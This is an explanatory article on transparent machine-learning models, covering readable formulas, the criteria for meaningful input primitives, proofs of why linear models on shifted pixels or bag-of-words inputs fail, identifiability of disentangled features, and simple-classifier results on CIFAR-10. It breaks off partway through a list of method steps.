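# Why pixels and tokens lack the meaningful primitives that transparent models need

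## What transparent models require of their inputs

In machine learning, a transparent model is a prediction formula whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. The familiar ones are short, such as a points table that a doctor adds up, a few if-then rules, or a weighted sum with a handful of terms. The opposite is a black box, which is either a trade secret or, like most large neural networks, too complicated for anyone to follow. People mostly build transparent models for high-stakes decisions in hospitals and courts, where someone may need to check or contest a prediction.

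A transparent model's primitives are the smallest input units that its rules and weights apply to. In a hospital table, the primitives are columns such as age or number of past strokes. In a photograph they are pixels, and in a document they are words or pieces of words. A person may learn a good deal from reading a formula over columns and almost nothing from reading one over pixels, even when the two formulas have the same shape and length.

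### Three readable formulas

The sparse linear model is the easiest to write down. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₚ stand for the p facts on record about a case. The model multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

If the weighted sum of the facts passes a threshold, the answer is yes. "Sparse" means most of the weights are exactly zero, so only a few facts enter the sum. Fitting sets the weights once, from past cases, and the same weights then apply to everybody.

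A scoring system is a sparse linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, or points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sets out the fitting problem as a search, over whole numbers from −10 to 10, for the points that make this quantity smallest:

(average error on the training cases) + λ × (number of nonzero points)

The constant λ is the penalty for each term. If the error is the share of cases the model gets wrong, then λ = 0.01 means that an extra term has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth including. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a finished example, a screening score for sleep apnea. The score gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 for one of at least 40, and it subtracts 6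 for women. Anyone with more than 1 point screens positive. A woman of 64 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she should have the diagnostic test. Without hypertension, she would score 0 and screen negative.

Rudin and colleagues show why rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model can produce a poor scoring system. Suppose the weights are 5.3 and 6.1, followed by a long tail of 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and so on. Rounding leaves 5, 6 and a row of zeros, which removes the small weights even though together they may have carried much of the signal.

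*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) defines a rule list as an ordered series of rules of the form "if p, then predict q", with a default prediction at the end. The first rule whose condition holds for a case decides the prediction, so a rule list doesn't add anything up. The paper's search algorithm, CORELS, finds the list that best balances training error and length. Its inputs must be yes-or-no facts, so a quantity like age has to be divided into bands.

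### One case through a rule list

Rudin, Barnett and colleagues, in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of 2023 lecture slides that shares its title with the 2021 survey, show a CORELS list for predicting whether the police will arrest a person again within two years. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. Aged 19 or 20, and male: arrest.
2. Aged 21 or 22, with two or three prior offences: arrest.
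3. More than three prior offences: arrest.
4. Everyone else: no arrest.

Rule 1 does not apply to a woman of 22 with three prior offences. Her age and record both fall within the ranges in rule 2, so the prediction is arrest and rule 3 is not used. When she turns 23, rule 2 no longer covers her age, and rule 3 requires more than three offences, so the last line applies and the prediction changes to no arrest.

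A reader can judge this list's rules as well as check its steps. The list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but for a 19-year-old woman only if she has at least four prior offences. Many people would object to that, and they need no training in statistics to notice it. They can inspect the age bands in the same way. The list that Angelino and colleagues originally published uses 18 to 20 and 21 to 23, so under that version the woman's birthday would have changed nothing, and a reader can work out in about a minute who else the difference affects.

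Each step of the calculation is readable only because the reader knows what each column means. If we changed only the column names, to x₁, x₂ and x₃, the calculation would give the same answers, but nobody could tell whether x₂ is fair to use or whether a clerk has mistyped x₃, or even see that the list treats men and women differently.

Readability is also a fairly modest achievement. Angelino and colleagues warn that CORELS models are only predictive, not causal, and leave out the costs of true and false positives and of gathering the information. The researchers therefore think nobody should use the models as they stand to make policy.

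### Decomposability, and three tests for a primitive

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton notes that this requires the inputs themselves to be individually interpretable, which rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. He distinguishes decomposability from simulatability, which means that a person can take in the whole model at once and work through it in reasonable time, and from algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these distinctions to classify models.

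By Lipton's wording, the list with x₁, x₂ and x₃ is simulatable, since anyone can run it with a pencil, but it is not decomposable. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) rules this out by counting a model as simulatable only if it is also decomposable, which requires every input to be readily interpretable. This version seems more sensible, because otherwise a weighted sum over three pixels would count as a fully understood model of what is in a photograph.

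Lipton asks whether a person understands the input, and Rudin and colleagues also ask whether each feature helps predict the answer by itself. They describe two extremes of data. In tabular data, the features are categories or quantities, and each one is a meaningful predictor. In raw data, such as images, sound files and text, each pixel, bit or word "is not useful on its own".

Each input must also stand for the same thing in every case, a condition that follows from the formula but is not explicit in either source. The weight wⱼ is a single number that multiplies xⱼ in every case. If xⱼ stands for different things in different cases, wⱼ can only be a kind of average over them, and a reader who takes it for the importance of any one of them is mistaken.

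A meaningful primitive must meet three criteria. It must be nameable, so a person can say what it is. It must be stable, meaning the same thing in every case. It must also be informative alone, bearing on the answer even without the other inputs. For predicting arrest, age easily meets all three. A count of prior offences does too, although its stability depends on police and courts recording offences the same way for everyone.

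The requirement that each input be informative alone is stricter for some models than for others. A linear model adds each term's share regardless of the rest, so it cannot use a fact that matters only in combination with another. A rule list can join conditions, and in the arrest list sex appears only together with age. Joining two or three conditions is harmless, but people can keep only about seven items in mind at once, a figure that Rudin and colleagues take from an old psychological finding. An input that carries evidence only jointly with several hundred others is therefore unsuitable for any model that a person is meant to read.

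The tests are also a minimum, because even a nameable, stable input can have a weight that changes sign depending on the model's other inputs. Lipton gives the example of vaccination, whose association with flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

### Pixels

A pixel is one cell in the grid of a digital image. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) represents an image as an array of numbers x(i, j, k), where i is the row, j the column and k the colour channel. A greyscale X-ray has one channel, and a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. A small colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels is therefore 120,000 numbers, which can be stored as one row of a table with 120,000 columns.

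Those columns do have names, such as "green value at row 80, column 131", but the names give only a colour channel and a position and don't identify the object there. A bigger problem is that the same cell falls on a bird's wing in one photograph and on a branch in the next, and even a slight movement of the camera changes what it shows. One brightness value is almost useless as evidence of the bird's species. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, also contrasts easily identified factors like age or height with raw colour values, which are often not very interpretable by themselves.

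Pixels are often, but probably not always, unsuitable inputs for a transparent model. On a scanned form with a tick box in a fixed corner, a pixel inside the box has a name and a steady meaning, and it may be enough to show whether the box is ticked. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro, a task for which the tint of almost any single pixel is a clue. Pixels fail as inputs for ordinary photographs of objects, where position can vary and the answer depends on shape.

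*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that swapping any two columns of a table loses no information, whereas pixels and words have an order and neighbours. This is why models that treat each feature separately stay competitive on tables. In a picture, shape depends on how the pixels are arranged. An edge, for example, is a difference between neighbouring pixels, and a formula that weighs each pixel separately has no term for that difference.

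### Words and tokens

A token is a piece of text that a language model takes as input. It may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so "unreadable" might become "un", "read" and "able". The network then replaces each piece with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. Simpler text classifiers don't use embeddings. They have one column for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 if the document contains the word and a 0 if it does not, so their input at least looks like a table.

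A whole word is nameable almost by definition. A fragment such as "un" is less nameable because it is hard to say what it stands for without the next piece. Words are moderately stable. "Bank" has two common meanings, and "good" counts differently after "not". Whether a word is informative alone depends on the word and the question. "Refund" in a customer's email probably helps a lot in judging whether the email is a complaint, while "the" doesn't help at all.

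Researchers disagree about whether words can serve as meaningful primitives. Rudin and colleagues class words with pixels, as not useful on their own. Their 2023 slides call pixels, words and bits of a sound wave "individually uninterpretable". The first claim is about evidence and the second is about meaning, and for words the second seems wrong in any everyday sense. Other researchers treat words as understandable. Ribeiro and colleagues propose LIME, a method that explains one prediction of a black box by fitting a small linear model to its behaviour on similar inputs. The small model needs primitives that people understand, so they use the presence or absence of words for text, and patches of similar neighbouring pixels rather than single pixels for images. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) similarly lists image patches or visual concepts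 as the understandable replacement for pixels, and words as the understandable replacement for embeddings.

The claim about evidence can be tested with data, and an example from Ribeiro and colleagues gives evidence both for and against it. They examined a classifier that used single words to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. One of the words it relied on was "Posting", which appears in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A single word can evidently be very useful for prediction. But "Posting" is not a reason to classify a post as atheist, because it comes from the way the messages were formatted and has no connection with atheism. A classifier that relies on it would make mistakes on text from other sources. One odd dataset cannot show how often ordinary words both predict a class and give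 a reason for choosing it.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call the table the most understandable data format, but say images and texts are perhaps even easier for the human brain. In their account, converting an image or text into a vector for an algorithm makes it harder to understand. A person who understands the photograph cannot understand its 120,000 numbers one at a time.

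### Columns that fail

Putting an input in a table does not make it meaningful, since pixels fit in a table too. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar view from work almost entirely on ordinary columns, arguing that models are "only as interpretable as their features". Its most telling example is a tool that helped social workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse. The tool's model, a sparse linear method called the lasso, used more than 400 features to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. People had chosen the features by hand and worded them in natural language. Even so, when the researchers showed screeners how much each feature contributed to the score, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features themselves and had little to do with the type of model or explanation. One feature read "role of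 child is sibling is FALSE". Another lowered the risk score if both parents' dates of birth were missing, and a domain expert could not imagine why that would protect a child.

Zytek and colleagues conclude that "interpretable" is too coarse a word for features, and they divide it into a taxonomy of properties. Several of these describe what makes a feature nameable. A readable feature uses no unfamiliar codes, so "x12" fails. A human-worded feature is phrased as its users would phrase it, so "gender: male" is better than "gender is male: TRUE". An understandable feature refers to a real-world measure that people can reason about, which "age" does and "log(humidity)" may not. The taxonomy also distinguishes predictive features, which correlate with the answer, from meaningful ones, which users have reason to believe are related to it. "Posting" and the missing dates of birth are predictive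 but not meaningful.

Zytek and colleagues don't list stability as a separate property, but their "trackable" property comes close. It requires a clear link from a feature's value back to the raw data behind it. Experts who monitored satellites asked for this because some of the readings they saw were real and others were imputed, meaning that software had filled a gap with an estimate. A column that mixes the two has different meanings in different rows. A stricter property, "simulatable", requires that a user could recompute the feature from the raw data. "Test grade over time" isn't simulatable because it could refer to a trend or to a difference from the average.

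Routine data preparation can do the damage too. One of their examples is a public dataset on forest cover, in which each row describes a patch of land 30 metres square. The same fact about two of the patches, their elevation, can look like this:

| Form of the column | Higher patch | Lower patch |
|---|---|---|
| Metres | 3179 | 2157 |
| Equal-width band | Medium (2525–3192 m) | Low (1859–2525 m) |
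| Standardised value | 0.784 | −2.87 |
| Ecological zone | Subalpine | Foothills |

Standardising rescales a column so that values from different columns are comparable, which helps many fitting procedures, but no forester would recognise the resulting numbers. Principal component analysis goes further by blending several columns into new composite ones, and gives the higher patch a value of −1.965 on a column called "PCA 1". A rule list over that column would be as short as the arrest list, but only about as informative as one over pixels. The ecological zones are less precise, but they are probably the easiest version for a specialist to use.

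Most of this rests on the researchers' experience in five applied projects, along with some user studies, and comparatively little rests on measurement. Such measurement seems to be rare across the field. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found only one that measured the features' interpretability directly, by asking users.

A table in the survey by Rudin and colleagues suggests that file format is the wrong way to separate raw data from tabular data. It lists medical records among its examples of raw data, but it also recommends generalized additive models, which fit a curve to each column and add the curves up, for large-scale medical record data. Both entries are reasonable. A record made up of free notes and machine readings is raw until a person makes its primitives meaningful by turning it into columns for age, blood pressure and diagnosis.

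### What changes for images

Nobody can do that work by hand for every photograph, and Rudin and colleagues do not defend short formulas over pixels. They write that sparsity is usually part of interpretability for tabular data but generally not for natural images, and they ask whether an image classifier that used only a few pixels would be interpretable. Rudin had earlier written, more bluntly, that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". The rounding example suggests one reason. The evidence in a photograph is spread across thousands of pixels, so nearly all the weights are small, and a formula that keeps only the largest few discards most of what the picture shows. The weights it keeps would still apply only to positions in the image.

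Their conclusion is that the definition of interpretability changes with the data, and that for visual data one may want visual explanations. The models they favour for images are neural networks, either ones that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples, called prototypes, or ones that keep recognisable concepts separate inside the network. Designs of this kind generally have two stages. An encoder, which is a learned network, turns the raw input x into a limited number of features h₁(x), h₂(x), …, hₘ(x). A final layer then combines the features in a simple way, for instance as a weighted sum:

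f(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₘhₘ(x)

This is the linear model with hⱼ(x) in place of xⱼ. Its weights are just as easy to read, but its primitives are now the outputs of a network that may have millions of parameters. Lipton's condition applies to each of these outputs, so someone must be able to say what h₃ represents, and it must represent the same thing in every picture. The meaning of an "age" column rests on a birth certificate, but the meaning of h₃ depends on what training produced, so a label such as "red wing" is only a hypothesis. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose full calculations people can understand, from partially interpretable ones, and prefer the former for most tabular problems. By this distinction, a large encoder with a readable final layer is partially interpretable at best, however few terms the layer has.

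## What can be proved about pixels, words and learned factors

If an object can appear anywhere in a picture, a linear model with fixed pixel weights can use only the picture's total brightness. The proof is short and consists mostly of adding inequalities.

### Why shifting leaves only brightness

Take a row of n pixels and join its two ends, so that a pattern moving off the right-hand end comes back on the left. This movement is a cyclic shift. Suppose there are two classes of pictures, A and B, each closed under shifts, which means that a class contains every shifted copy of every picture in it. Suppose also that a linear model with pixel weights w₁, …, wₙ and a threshold t separates them:

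w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > t for every picture in A

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ < t for every picture in B

Choose any picture in A. All n of its shifted copies are in A too, so the first inequality holds n times. Add up these n inequalities and divide by n. Over the full set of shifts, each pixel value lands on each position exactly once, so it meets every weight once, and the result is

w̄ × (x₁ + … + xₙ) > t

where w̄ is the average of the weights. The same steps for a picture in B give the same expression with "<". A model that gives every pixel the weight w̄ therefore separates the classes just as well, and it uses only total brightness. If A and B contain pictures of equal brightness, no linear model on pixels can separate them.

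Four pixels are enough for an example. Write 1 for a lit pixel and 0 for a dark one. Class A contains the pictures with two lit neighbours: 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1001. Class B contains those with two lit pixels that are not neighbours: 1010 and 0101. Every picture has two lit pixels, so brightness is useless and a linear model must fail. Four of the pictures show this directly:

- 1100 and 0011 require w₁ + w₂ > t and w₃ + w₄ > t, so all four weights add up to more than 2t.
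- 1010 and 0101 require w₁ + w₃ < t and w₂ + w₄ < t, so the same four weights add up to less than 2t.

None of these four pictures wraps round the end of the row, so the contradiction would remain if the ends were not joined. It can also be seen geometrically. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) explains that a linear rule that separates two sets of views must also separate all blends within one set from all blends within the other. An equal blend of 1100 and 0011 is the same uniform grey as an equal blend of 1010 and 0101, so no linear rule can separate the two pairs.

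Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, proved a general form of this argument while studying the perceptron, an early learning machine that adds up weighted tests of a picture and compares the total with a threshold. Their group invariance theorem concerns properties that stay the same under a group of movements, such as all shifts. Suppose the movements only turn the tests into one another. If a weighted sum of the tests detects such a property, then so does some weighted sum that gives equal weights to tests the movements can turn into one another. Shifts can move any pixel to any other, so when the tests are single pixels, they all get the same weight. For black figures on a white background, the sum then depends only on the figure's area.

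*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows that, for greyscale pictures, a linear rule can separate two shift-closed classes only if every picture in one is brighter overall than every picture in the other. Overall brightness may be enough to tell day from night. Rotation about a fixed centre loses slightly less information. According to *Learning from Few Samples* (2021), averaging a picture over all rotations preserves the average brightness along each circle around the centre, whereas averaging over all shifts removes all detail.

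Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2021), in *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations*, derive a formula for how many ways a linear model can sort objects into two classes when the objects can change position. Ten objects that differ in total brightness can be sorted into two classes in 1,024 ways. A linear model on ten or more pixels can produce all of them if each object stays in one place and no picture is a weighted sum of the others. The formula gives only 20 if each object can appear at every position, however many pixels the pictures have.

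### Pairs of pixels, and figures in one piece

A rule list can solve the four-pixel example, because a rule can join conditions:

1. Pixels 1 and 2 both lit: neighbours.
2. Pixels 2 and 3 both lit: neighbours.
3. Pixels 3 and 4 both lit: neighbours.
4. Pixels 4 and 1 both lit: neighbours.
5. Anything else: not neighbours.

With only four pixels, a list of the two pictures in class B would be even shorter. That shortcut doesn't work on larger rings. On a ring of n pixels, a list of lit pairs needs n rules to tell lit neighbours from lit pixels two apart. A 200 by 200 pixel picture with joined edges has 40,000 places for two lit pixels side by side, so the list has 40,000 rules. Each rule is easy to read, but 40,000 are too many for anyone to read. A rule for a real object would also have to name far more than two pixels.

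A linear model can also use pairs of pixels if it has an extra column for each pair that equals 1 when both pixels are lit. By the group invariance theorem, all pairs of neighbours can share one weight, so the model needs only the number of lit neighbouring pairs. This count is 1 for 1100 and 0 for 1010. It doesn't refer to any particular pixel, and it is a meaningful primitive because it is nameable, stable and informative on its own.

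Minsky and Papert define the order of a property as the smallest number k for which a weighted sum of tests, each examining at most k pixels, can detect the property. Some properties of shape have a surprisingly low order, such as convexity, which has order at most 3 because a figure is convex if the midpoint between any two of its points is also in the figure. This rule is easy to understand because it refers to points in general, but a model that has to list the points is harder to understand, since a picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains about 50 million pairs.

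Models limited to low-order features also miss some obvious differences. A 6 turned upside down reads as a 9. For every pair of black pixels in the 6, the 9 has a pair separated by the same distance along the same direction, so both figures have the same number of each kind of pair. When both figures can shift position, no linear model on pixels and pairs can tell them apart.

Other properties have no fixed order at all. The best-known example, from Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, is connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Their simplest proof is about tests that each cover only a small patch of the picture, and it uses four figures. Three long parallel bars can provide them. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar either to the top one or to the bottom one:

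| Link at left end | Link at right end | In one piece? |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | No |
| Bottom | Top | Yes |
| Top | Bottom | Yes |
| Bottom | Bottom | No |

The first figure must score below the threshold, and moving either the left or the right link down must raise the score above it. No patch covers both ends, so moving both links raises the score by the sum of the two increases. The last figure then scores higher than either connected figure, and the model wrongly classifies it as connected.

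Larger patches help only until the bars become larger than the patches. Minsky and Papert also show that the same problem arises when the limit is on the number of pixels in a test instead of the size of the patch. On a 100-by-100 grid, some tests would each have to combine many hundreds of pixels, far more than anyone could keep in mind. Yet connectedness is a fairly simple idea. The 1967 paper includes a step-by-step procedure for testing it that scans the picture, follows the figure's edges and keeps track of only two positions at a time. A person can follow that procedure, but it is neither a weighted sum nor a short rule list.

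### Aligned pictures and networks with more layers

The shift proof does not apply to aligned pictures, where the object is in the same place in every picture, so a position can carry information. Minsky and Papert give the example of a seesaw with seven marked points, some of which hold a pebble. The model gives the points weights from −3 to 3, adds the weights of those that hold a pebble, and predicts a tip to the right if the sum is positive. This is in effect a linear model on seven pixels, and it is completely readable because each input has a fixed place and a known effect. Centred handwritten digits are less aligned than the seesaw but more aligned than holiday photographs, and only experiments can show how well pixel weights work on them.

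*On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) measures the effect of movement by the number of training examples needed. If objects k pixels wide can lie anywhere in pictures p pixels wide, the best linear method needs a number of examples proportional to p². If a program first moves every object to the centre, only k² pixels matter. For objects 20 pixels wide in pictures 200 pixels wide, that is 400 pixels instead of 40,000.

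A linear model with N inputs can usually sort up to about 2N fixed points into arbitrary classes. Chung and colleagues calculate that if each point becomes a set that stretches without limit in D directions, the model can sort only about 2N/(1 + 2D) sets, so ten directions reduce the number by a factor of 21. The calculation assumes that the sets point in random directions. Farrell and colleagues note that this is badly wrong for the shifted copies of an object, so the formula is only a rough guide for pictures.

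All of these limits apply to a single layer of weights. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a university course page, describes how funding agencies and much of the field misread them as limits on neural networks in general. A second layer can combine pixels into the pair tests that the four-pixel problem needs. A convolutional layer, the standard component of image networks, applies the same small pattern of weights, called a filter, at every position, followed by a nonlinear step. In a shorter paper with the same title as their earlier one, Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) show that each filter gives a shift-proof linear rule exactly one more dimension, the filter's average response over the picture.

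This average is stable under shifts, so it meets one condition for a meaningful primitive, but the mathematics does not provide a name for it. The same is true of features in deeper networks. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, found that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, reshapes the sets of views so that a linear rule can separate more of them. That explains why a simple final layer can work well on an encoder's features, even when nobody can name them.

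### Word order and negation

Suppose a text classifier's input columns record how often each word occurs. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words once each, so their rows are identical. Any model that uses only these columns, even a deep neural network, must assign both sentences the same label. The word order is missing from the input, whereas in the four-pixel problem the pixels hold all the information but a linear model cannot use it.

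Negation, by contrast, is a problem specifically for linear models. Let the words "good", "bad" and "not" have weights g, b and n, and let c be a constant that the model adds to every score. A positive total means praise. To get four short phrases right, the model needs:

- "good": g + c > 0
- "not bad": n + b + c > 0
- "bad": b + c < 0
- "not good": n + g + c < 0

Adding the first two lines gives g + b + n + 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives g + b + n + 2c < 0. These cannot both be true, so no choice of weights gets all four phrases right. This happens because "not" contributes the same amount wherever it occurs, but it would have to lower the score of "good" and raise the score of "bad". Minsky and Papert give four inequalities of the same form for a two-pixel picture where the task is to detect "both lit or neither".

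Bigrams, or pairs of consecutive words, solve the problem. Give "good" a weight of 1 and "bad" a weight of −1, set n and c to zero, and add one column for each two-word phrase:

| Phrase | From single words | From the bigram | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | none | 1 |
| bad | −1 | none | −1 |
| not good | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| not bad | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The linear model is still readable, but it takes slightly more care. The weight of −2 is a correction added to the weight for "good", so a reader who takes it as the full score for "not good" will think the phrase is twice as negative as it is.

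Words also keep far more of their information under shifts than pixels do. Suppose a text classifier has a separate column for every word at every position. If a phrase can start anywhere, the averaging argument merges the columns for the same word, leaving one count for each word in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000 counts, each labeled with its word. For black pixels, the same argument leaves only one number, the total count. Merging positions also makes bigrams much more compact than pixel pairs. A single column for "not good" covers the whole document, while the pixel rule list needed a new rule for every position.

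Bigrams do not restore word order completely. "The food was good but the service was bad" and "the service was good but the food was bad" contain exactly the same eight bigrams, so a model that uses only bigrams cannot distinguish the customer who liked the food from the one who didn't. A model that uses trigrams can, because only the first sentence contains "food was good". However, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million bigrams and a trillion trigrams. Most of them never occur, but a table of those that do is still long.

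The negation proof shows only that a single-word model can't get all four phrases right. It gives no reason to expect the model to do badly on ordinary reviews, where "not good" may be rare and other words may convey the same sentiment. How often the problem matters in practice has to be measured.

### Why unlabelled data cannot pick out the factors

An encoder might learn better primitives than pixels or words, such as the size and brightness of an object. Researchers call learned features disentangled if a change in one underlying factor changes only one feature. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no amount of unlabelled data alone can guarantee disentangled features.

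The idea is easiest to see with two factors. Suppose every picture shows a disc, and its size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently. Measure each on a scale where it follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The joint density is then

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) × exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the point (0, 0), so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

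u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. Someone could describe the pictures in terms of u₁ and u₂ instead of size and brightness. To draw a disc, they would choose u₁ and u₂, work out the size and brightness from them, and draw as before. The same pictures would appear equally often, so no collection of unlabelled pictures can provide evidence for one description over the other. Yet u₁ is high for large, bright discs and u₂ is high for small, bright ones, so both change if the disc grows.

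The choice between the original and rotated factors greatly affects how easily a reader can understand a transparent final layer. Suppose the correct answer depends only on size. With the original factors the formula is f = z₁, and with the rotated ones it is f = 0.71u₁ − 0.71u₂. Both give the same predictions, but a reader can see from the first that size decides the answer, whereas the second has two equally important features with no everyday names. A penalty on the number of terms would favour the first formula. If the answer depended on size plus brightness, though, the same penalty would favour using u₁, which mixes the two.

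The theorem extends well beyond the example to any two or more independent factors with a density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve the factors' distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. This holds even for uniform distributions, which a simple rotation would change. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, still covers only independent factors but predicts a similar result for dependent ones.

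The theorem does not show that every encoder will fail. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for possible structure in real data, and that a training method might naturally settle on the true factors. Locatello and colleagues looked for such a tendency by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven fairly simple datasets. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to recognise the good models without labels. Settings that had worked on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another in only 59.3% of trials.

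### What extra information can fix

The usual reply is that real learners often have more than unlabelled pictures. Factors are identifiable if the data and assumptions determine them, usually up to their order and scale. An old result shows that factors are identifiable without labels if they are independent and non-Gaussian and the observations are fixed weighted sums of them. But photographs are not weighted sums of size, brightness and position, and Locatello and colleagues note that the result generally fails for nonlinear mixtures.

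They suggest grouped examples, sequences in time and interaction as more promising sources of information. In the disc example, each of these can distinguish z₁ and z₂ from their mixtures:

- **Grouping.** Suppose the pictures come in pairs that show discs of the same size in different light. The feature z₁ stays constant within each pair, while u₁ and u₂ both change.
- **Time.** Suppose the pictures are frames of a film in which size changes slowly and brightness flickers. If the correlation between one frame and the next is 0.9 for size and 0.1 for brightness, then u₁ in one frame has a correlation of −0.4 with u₂ in the next. The true factors show no such link.
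- **Intervention.** Someone turns up the lamp and changes nothing else. Only z₂ moves in the original description, but both variables move in the rotated one.

Labels work even more directly, because a few discs with known sizes would reveal the rotation. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about unlabelled pictures with no further assumptions. However, both methods depend on the extra information being correct. For example, if the lamp also makes the disc look larger, the intervention no longer isolates brightness.

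### From a true factor to a human concept

Even the true factors may not be concepts that people understand. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a ripe apple. Its appearance results from biological processes that most people could not describe, but nearly everyone uses the concept "red". The paper therefore compares a machine's features with the concepts of a particular person.

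Marconato and colleagues test whether a person can name a machine's features. The person has an imaginary knob for each concept, such as colour or shape, and can watch the features while turning it. If one feature responds to the colour knob in a way the person can follow, the person can call that feature "colour". In the simplest case, where each concept can change without affecting the others, each feature must depend on only one concept and must rise steadily or fall steadily as that concept increases, apart from random noise. Features that meet both conditions are called aligned.

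The first condition is disentanglement, which is not enough on its own. Suppose a feature depends only on size but takes the values 0.7 for small, 0.1 for medium and 0.9 for large. It is disentangled, but a positive weight on it does not mean that larger objects score higher, since medium objects score lowest. Without the second condition, a reader of the final layer could know which concept mattered and still misunderstand its effect.

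Some mixing of concepts is harmless. A machine might store an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks in terms of left-right and up-down. Marconato and colleagues allow this within a group of related concepts, as long as the person can follow the conversion. A mixture of nose shape and sky colour would be much harder to accept. Which mixtures people can follow is a question for psychology, and the researchers recommend user studies. Their conditions are definitions, which don't by themselves establish that people will understand the resulting features. They acknowledge that someone may misread an explanation made of aligned concepts because of inattention or too much information. Alignment also need not be perfect, since a model that grades apples needs a reliable meaning for "red" but perhaps not for "blue".

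Naming features takes far fewer labelled examples when they are aligned with a person's concepts. For ten yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching unaligned features could take up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, examples. With aligned features, the number grows only in proportion to the number of concepts, because varying each feature once is enough to find the concept it matches.

Training an encoder on concept labels avoids the impossibility theorem, because labels supply information that unlabelled pictures lack. But the learned features may still not align with the concepts, since a feature trained to predict one concept can also pick up information about others, which is known as leakage. The labels must also reflect the concepts of the person who will read the features. Labels gathered from websites or language models may combine several meanings of a word or leave out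 a concept that an expert needs. A doctor may rely on the term "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients, so features that a doctor can read may be useless to a patient.

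## Experiments with simple classifiers on images

The shift proof applies to objects that can appear anywhere in a picture. Photographers usually put the main object near the middle, so a linear model on the pixels of real photographs should do better than it could from total brightness alone. Several experiments measure how much better it does by keeping the classifier simple and changing only its input.

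### Pixels and patches on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including birds, cats, ships and trucks. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how paid students checked web image search results and rejected pictures that did not show the right class. They could keep a picture if the object was partly hidden or at an odd angle but still recognisable.

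Krizhevsky fitted linear classifiers to raw pixels. A linear classifier computes one weighted sum for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Krizhevsky also fitted them to 10,000 features that a simple network had learned from about two million unlabelled images, and found these features far more useful than pixels. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, give Krizhevsky's raw-pixel score as 37.3%. Their own linear classifier reached 79.6% on features built from small image patches.

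Krizhevsky used a different fitting method from Coates and colleagues, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, although both methods produce one weighted sum per class. Coates and colleagues also report scores of 31.8% with raw pixels and 51.5% with patch features on STL-10, a dataset with only 100 labelled examples per class.

Their method has six steps:

1. Cut out squares six pixels wide at random from unlabelled pictures. Each square, or patch, is 108 numbers.
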